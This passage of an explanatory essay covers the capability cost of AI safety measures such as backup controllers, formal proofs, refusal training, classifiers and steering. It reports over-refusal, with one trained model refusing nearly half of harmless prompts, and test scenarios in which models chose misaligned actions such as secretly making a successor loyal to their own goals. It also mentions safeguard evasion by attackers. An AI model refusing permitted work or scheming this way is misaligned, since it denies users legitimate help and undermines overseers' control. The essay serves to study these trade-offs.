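Another design keeps a simple backup controller ready, such as full braking. Before each action, the filter checks whether the backup could still bring the plant to safety afterwards. If not, the backup takes over. A car at 30 metres per second that can brake at 6 m/s² needs 75 metres to stop, so the filter lets the policy drive until the car is 75 metres from an obstacle. On ice, the car may brake at only 2 m/s² and need 225 metres. For the guarantee to hold on ice, the car must keep the larger distance on dry roads too, unless it can measure the grip of its tyres.

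With either design, the guarantee holds for any policy, so the developer can train the network for performance alone. The guarantee instead depends on assumptions about the plant model, the sensors and the actuators. If engineers learn the plant model from data, the guarantee is only as reliable as their bound on the model's error. If the filter gets its distances from a neural network that interprets camera images, the developer again has to show that a classifier-like network is robust.

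### Proofs for ordinary code

A filter is also software, so a programming error can defeat it even if the mathematics is right. Formal verification rules out specified errors by proving a property of the code for every permitted input, and a computer checks each step of the proof. This takes too much expert work for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

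AI models can now write some machine-checkable proofs, which could reduce that expense. But each proof covers only the property someone wrote down, under stated conditions. For example, a proof that a program never crashes with a memory error doesn't show that the program computes the right answers. Similarly, a proof about a safety filter could show that the code always enforces dh/dt ≥ −γh for the modelled plant, but not that the brakes work as modelled.

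This kind of proof takes a lot of labour and computing time but doesn't make the finished program worse at its task. In certified training, by contrast, developers obtain the proof by giving up accurate networks that they cannot verify. Reducing the work of writing proofs helps most with the ordinary code around a network. For the network itself, a developer must also find a property worth proving, which is difficult when the task has no formal definition, such as recognizing a cat.

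## What safety taxes have been measured in language models and agents?

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, put filters around them and test the result, because nobody can yet prove that a model will refuse every such request. The safety taxes they measure therefore come from methods that make models more robust without proving that they will always refuse.

### The first measurements

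In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) asked whether alignment imposes a "tax" by making a model less capable. They used a mild safety measure, a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. They tested models of up to 52 billion parameters with and without the prompt.

On two Python coding tests, the prompt made small models significantly worse but the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models noticeably better. On a word-prediction test, it slightly lowered scores at every model size, though changes to the test's formatting affected scores much more. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger measures might still reduce performance.

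Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people prefer, is a stronger safety measure. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that lost some of its earlier abilities during this training. Most remedies also weakened the alignment. Of the methods compared, averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF gave the best trade-off. The researchers then averaged different layers in different proportions to improve on it.

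*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) links the safety tax to training in stages, since a later safety stage can degrade abilities the model learned earlier. Any measured tax describes one method applied to one model. Another method might reach the same safety with a smaller loss of ability, so the measurement alone doesn't show how much loss is unavoidable.

### Safety training for reasoning models

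A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured what happens when such a model receives safety training after its reasoning training. Their main model, s1.1-32B, has 32 billion parameters. They trained it on 1,000 harmful questions from one of two datasets, going through the data five times:

- DirectRefusal pairs each question with a short, fixed thought and a refusal.
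- SafeChain pairs each question with a long chain of reasoning about safety.

They then tested the model on competition mathematics (AIME24), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500). They used a separate model to judge its answers to 1,000 new harmful prompts.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
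| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered average accuracy by 31 points, leaving it lower than before reasoning training. SafeChain removed about half of the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by only 7 points.

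SafeChain had different effects on two other reasoning models. It lowered a DeepSeek model's GPQA score by only 1 point and reduced harmful answers from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent. LIMO's GPQA score fell by 8 points, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* claims more generally that safety training can reduce safety. It cites an experiment on account deletion in which a model trained to resist attacks was less safe than the original model.

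Huang and colleagues write that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their experiments don't establish this, because they used one training recipe and two datasets and didn't search for the best trade-off. They suggest that the loss in the DeepSeek model was small because a larger DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so the text resembled what the smaller model would have written.

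### Rewriting the safety data

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Before safety training, they had the model rephrase every example in its own words. If a rewritten version exceeded 5,000 tokens or commented on the rewriting task, they used the original instead. They kept the training settings the same.

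The model s1.1-7B started with an average reasoning score of 57.8 per cent and gave safe answers to 38.3 per cent of harmful prompts, averaged over three tests.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, rewritten | Safe answers, original wording | Safe answers, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
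| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting the DirectRefusal examples reduced the loss from 39 points to 9, so about three quarters of the original loss came from their wording and not from learning to refuse. Safety was also slightly lower with the rewritten data. The largest drop, from 98.8 to 91.2 per cent, was on a test of disguised harmful requests.

In further experiments, the reasoning score fell as Xie and colleagues added more of the original data and rose as they replaced more of it with rewritten examples. Ten examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively. The researchers conclude that safety training may mainly activate knowledge the model already has. If so, much of the data in a larger set would change the model without making it safer.

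The remaining losses of 9 to 16 points are not a limit either, since the method changes only the wording. Measured safety also depends on the test. The model trained on R1-ACT gave safe answers to 98.4 per cent of prompts in the three tests above, but harmful answers to 40 per cent of prompts in a fourth.

### Rewarding safe reasoning

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained models by reinforcement learning instead of having them copy examples. After a brief warm-up on 100 prompts, the model received separate rewards for:

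- checking in its reasoning whether a request is harmful;
- keeping harmful content out of both its reasoning and its answer;
- giving an answer consistent with its reasoning;
- offering safe, useful advice when it refuses.

SAVeR² calls its safety rewards verifiable. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, reserve that term for rewards from a simple deterministic function, such as a check of a numerical answer. In SAVeR², another language model, GPT-4o, grades the safety of the responses, so a high reward shows only that GPT-4o approved them.

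The method also tries to prevent each safety update from harming reasoning. Let g_s be the change in the weights that improves safety fastest, and g_r the change that improves reasoning fastest. A small step of size η along g_s changes reasoning performance by approximately

η·(g_s · g_r).

If the product g_s · g_r is negative, the two goals conflict. The method then removes the conflicting part of the safety step:

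g̃_s = g_s − [(g_s · g_r)/|g_r|²]·g_r.

For example, let g_r = (0, 1). A safety step of (3, −1) becomes (3, 0), which is almost as long. A step of (1, −3) becomes (1, 0), which is less than a third of its original length, so a severe conflict slows safety training.

What remains is an effect proportional to η². Sun and colleagues prove that the total loss in reasoning after all steps is at most

(L/2)·Σ η²·|d|²,

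where d is the combined update at each step and L limits how fast the slope of reasoning performance can change. Small changes therefore reduce performance only slightly, as they do near a controller's optimum, but the projection has this effect even if the model doesn't start at an optimum.

The theorem covers the reasoning objective used in training but does not bound harmful answers. To preserve more of the safety step, the method also does not protect the reasoning examples that conflict most with that step, and performance is most likely to suffer on these tasks.

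The table gives average scores before and after training for three sizes of model:

| Parameters | Safety before | Safety after | General ability before | General ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 31.0 | 82.7 | 45.9 | 47.4 |
| 7 billion | 44.0 | 92.8 | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| 14 billion | 65.8 | 94.3 | 73.4 | 73.8 |

The safety tax is close to zero by these averages, but some individual scores fell. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, fell from 39.8 to 33.7 per cent. The model had also practised mathematics and coding during safety training. When Sun and colleagues left out this practice, its scores were 2.5 points lower on MATH500 and 3.6 points lower on LiveCodeBench. A fairer comparison would give the original model the same practice without the safety training.

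The largest loss was a rise in false refusals, which tests of mathematics and coding don't measure. On three sets of harmless prompts, many of which resemble dangerous ones, the original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7 per cent, and after SAVeR² training it refused 47.7 per cent. Extra training on harmless prompts lowered this to 22.3 per cent, but also lowered the average safety score on two tests from 99.0 to 96.1 per cent. The safety scores in the main comparison match those of the version that refused 47.7 per cent, so the nearly unchanged reasoning scores probably belong to that version too.

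### Safety in the original training text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, intervened much earlier, while the model was still learning from general text. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For one model, they added synthetic documents (about 1 per cent of the total) in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and choose well.

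They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor loyal to the model's own goals. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action in 45 per cent of cases, and the model with the added documents did so in 9 per cent. On questions from sources that the documents didn't cover, the rates were 40 and 6 per cent. After both models received the same further training and a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates were 34 and 9 per cent.

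The average score on seven capability tests fell from 49 to 45 per cent, including falls of 11 points on two reasoning tests. Adding the documents only in a short final stage kept most of the safety benefit with a smaller loss of capability. The average score was then 47 per cent, and the misalignment rate was 15.2 per cent, compared with 13.2 per cent when the documents were used throughout training.

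Each training run took about 20,000 hours of processor time, so Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition and can't determine how much of a 2-point difference is chance. The models were also tested on choosing between two written options, which doesn't establish how they would act as agents over many steps.

### Filters and weaker substitutes

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and screen its use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Because the two don't differ in training, comparing them isolates the effect of the safeguards.

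The blogger paddo (2026) took the difference for version 5.1 from Anthropic's results in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*. The safeguards lowered the score by 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, although the affected tasks were unrelated to cyberattacks.

The loss arises because a classifier, a smaller model that screens requests, sometimes mistakes ordinary work for an attack. In Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company explains that when its biology classifier flags a request, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers instead. With this kind of safeguard,

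loss = share of tasks rerouted × difference in success rate on those tasks.

If the substitute's success rate on rerouted tasks were 20 points lower, a loss of 5.1 points would mean that the classifier had rerouted about a quarter of all tasks. The developer can reduce the loss with a more accurate classifier or a better substitute, but a less sensitive classifier misses more attacks and a more capable substitute gives attackers more help. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of version 5.1 ran on the substitute model.

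False alarms matter because attacks are rare. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is an attack, and a classifier catches 99 per cent of attacks but also flags 1 per cent of harmless requests. Among 100,000 requests, it flags 99 attacks and 999 harmless requests, so about nine in ten flagged requests are harmless.

In mid-2026, Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 that targets the attack technique that had led to US export controls on the model. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocked over 99 per cent of attempts to use the technique. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99 per cent figure applies only to that technique and does not guarantee protection against new ones.

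Safeguards also take computation. A classifier must process harmless requests as well as dangerous ones, and a model that reasons about safety before answering writes more text. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports a trade-off between training methods. Teaching models to reason about safety increased the computation per answer, whereas training on preferences between answers led models to refuse 31.6 per cent of prompts in an over-refusal test.

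Analysing text alone may not be enough to remove all of the loss from filters. A security engineer and a criminal can send the same request for help finding a flaw in a program, and a classifier that reads only the request must treat them alike. Anthropic's application process for Mythos adds information about who is asking. This is like adding a sensor to a plant, which can remove a limit that no change of controller could.

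### Capability removed on purpose

Another approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Tice and colleagues cite earlier work in which rigorous filtering left models with very little knowledge of the targeted technical subjects.

If a developer removes text about cyberattacks from a model's training data, the safety tax would be any resulting loss of general capability that the developer wanted to keep, such as ordinary programming. A lower score on a hacking test doesn't count, because that is the purpose of removing the text. Measuring the tax would require comparing versions of the same model, trained with and without that text, on tests unrelated to attacks.

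The distinction is less clear for cybersecurity than for most subjects. Defenders also need to find and exploit flaws to fix them, so part of the lower hacking score is a real loss for defenders.

Removing knowledge makes the most sense for models with downloadable weights, because their users can run them without the developer's filters. The developer's own safeguards may also be weak. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government testers found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, one such model, helped with exploits and offensive operations without objection.

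Removing training data can do little harm to a model's other abilities. Tice and colleagues trained one model without most text about AI, replacing about 9 per cent of the data with other text. Its average capability score was 48 per cent, compared with 49 per cent without the replacement. The loss may be larger when removing text about cyberattacks, because it overlaps with programming, while text about AI has little to do with the skills they tested.

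### What would count as a guarantee?

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that most AI research improves average performance, while safety research must limit the worst case. For safety research, the 0.1 per cent of cases that failed therefore matter more than a score of 99.9 per cent.

Safety scores based on one attempt per prompt also understate the risk from a persistent attacker. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, gives the example of an attacker whose attempts each have an independent 1 per cent chance of success. Over 100 attempts, the attacker has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

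Huang, Xie, Tice and their colleagues all report success rates on test questions, which guarantee nothing about other questions. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) derives a guarantee, but it depends on strong assumptions. Steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations while the model runs. Developers find the vector by comparing activations for good and bad behaviour, and can choose its strength, r.

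Suppose that aligned and misaligned answers occupy separate regions of the model's final layer, and that the steering vector pushes towards the aligned region by at least a margin Δ. For each question, the theorem then implies

odds of an aligned answer ≥ original odds × e^(2Δλr),

where λ converts the steering strength into a change in the final layer. With enough steering, an aligned answer becomes almost certain for any prompt that meets the assumption, including an attack. The guarantee fails for prompts where the vector doesn't separate good answers from bad ones, and nobody can check every possible prompt. These prompts are outside the uncertainty set.

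### Must alignment reduce helpfulness?

Wolf and colleagues also prove that steering makes a model less likely to answer unrelated questions correctly, which is how they define helpfulness. They assume that the steering vector randomly affects the scores of correct and incorrect answers to these questions.

Random effects don't cancel. Raising an answer's score by x multiplies its weight by e^x, and lowering it by x multiplies its weight by e^(−x). The average of the two factors is about 1 + x²/2, so random changes increase the total weight of the wrong answers. If P₀ is the original probability of a correct answer, the new probability is at most

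P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀)·a·(1 + c²r²/2)],

where c measures the size of the random effect and a is a constant of at most 1. The next table uses a = 1, which gives the strictest bound, and values from the low end of the ranges that Wolf and colleagues fitted to their experiments (Δλ = 0.5 and c = 0.33). The model starts with a 25 per cent chance of an aligned answer and a 90 per cent chance of a correct one.

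| Steering strength r | Chance of an aligned answer, at least | Chance of a correct answer, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 90% |
| 1 | 48% | 89.5% |
| 2.5 | 80% | 87% |
| 5 | 98% | 79% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 58% |

In experiments with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, a strength of 2.5 was enough to turn behaviour from mostly misaligned to mostly aligned, with only a moderate loss in question answering. The curves for alignment and question answering both had roughly the predicted shapes.

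The theorem shows that steering must cause some loss if its side effects are random. If a vector had no effect on unrelated answers, c would be zero and the bound would no longer require a loss. The theorem also doesn't apply to every way of aligning a model. Wolf and colleagues note that ordinary training doesn't necessarily create random side effects, because it makes many small changes that can serve several goals together. Even for steering, the bound holds for a given question only with some probability, which is 80 per cent when ten candidate words account for most of the answer.

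*Beyond Shallow Alignment* proposes another conflict, which it calls a trilemma. The three goals are for safety training to spread refusal across many parts of the network, leave other abilities intact, and let engineers correct the behaviour with local edits. None of the methods tested achieved all three without drawbacks, though a better method might.

Ulurmak and Kurban argue that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable. The evidence on reasoning losses supports them, since rewriting the same examples removed most of one such loss. It gives less support to the idea that the loss will disappear entirely, because SAVeR² preserved most reasoning ability but refused many more harmless requests.

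### Comparison with control theory

Some of the earlier predictions from control theory fit these results better than others. The prediction about delay in unstable environments doesn't apply, because none of the tests involves such an environment.

In most of the results, a small amount of robustness reduces ability only slightly. In the steering table, doubling the strength from 2.5 to 5 increases the loss from 3 to 11 points, close to the fourfold increase that a quadratic loss would produce. Averaging a model's weights from before and after RLHF could test this more directly. If the loss is quadratic, the model halfway between the two should have only a quarter of the full tax. Some models gained ability, including the larger ones with Askell and colleagues' prompt. This is consistent with the prediction if those models started below their best performance.

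The evidence for a steep rise near the limit is weaker. In Huang and colleagues' main experiment, removing the first half of the harmful answers lowered accuracy by 7 points, and removing nearly all the rest lowered it by another 24. But the second result came from training on a different dataset, DirectRefusal. Xie and colleagues later reduced harmful answers on the same kind of test from 55 to 2 per cent in a smaller model, and accuracy fell by only 9 points. Much of the apparent steepness was therefore probably due to the DirectRefusal data.

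Anthropic's new classifier raises more false alarms because it covers one more attack technique. This is consistent with a safety tax that grows with the uncertainty set, but a single change isn't enough to show how fast the tax grows. A more accurate classifier could also cover the same technique with fewer false alarms.

Reasoning training gives the clearest case of better nominal performance reducing a safety margin. In Huang and colleagues' study, it raised the main model's average accuracy from 41 to 63 per cent and its rate of harmful answers from 17 to 60 per cent. Among their three reasoning models, those with higher GPQA scores also gave more harmful answers. The main model may have forgotten its safety training because the reasoning data contained little about safety, rather than because reasoning and safety conflict. In Sun and colleagues' study, the larger reasoning models were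 more capable and safer even before safety training.
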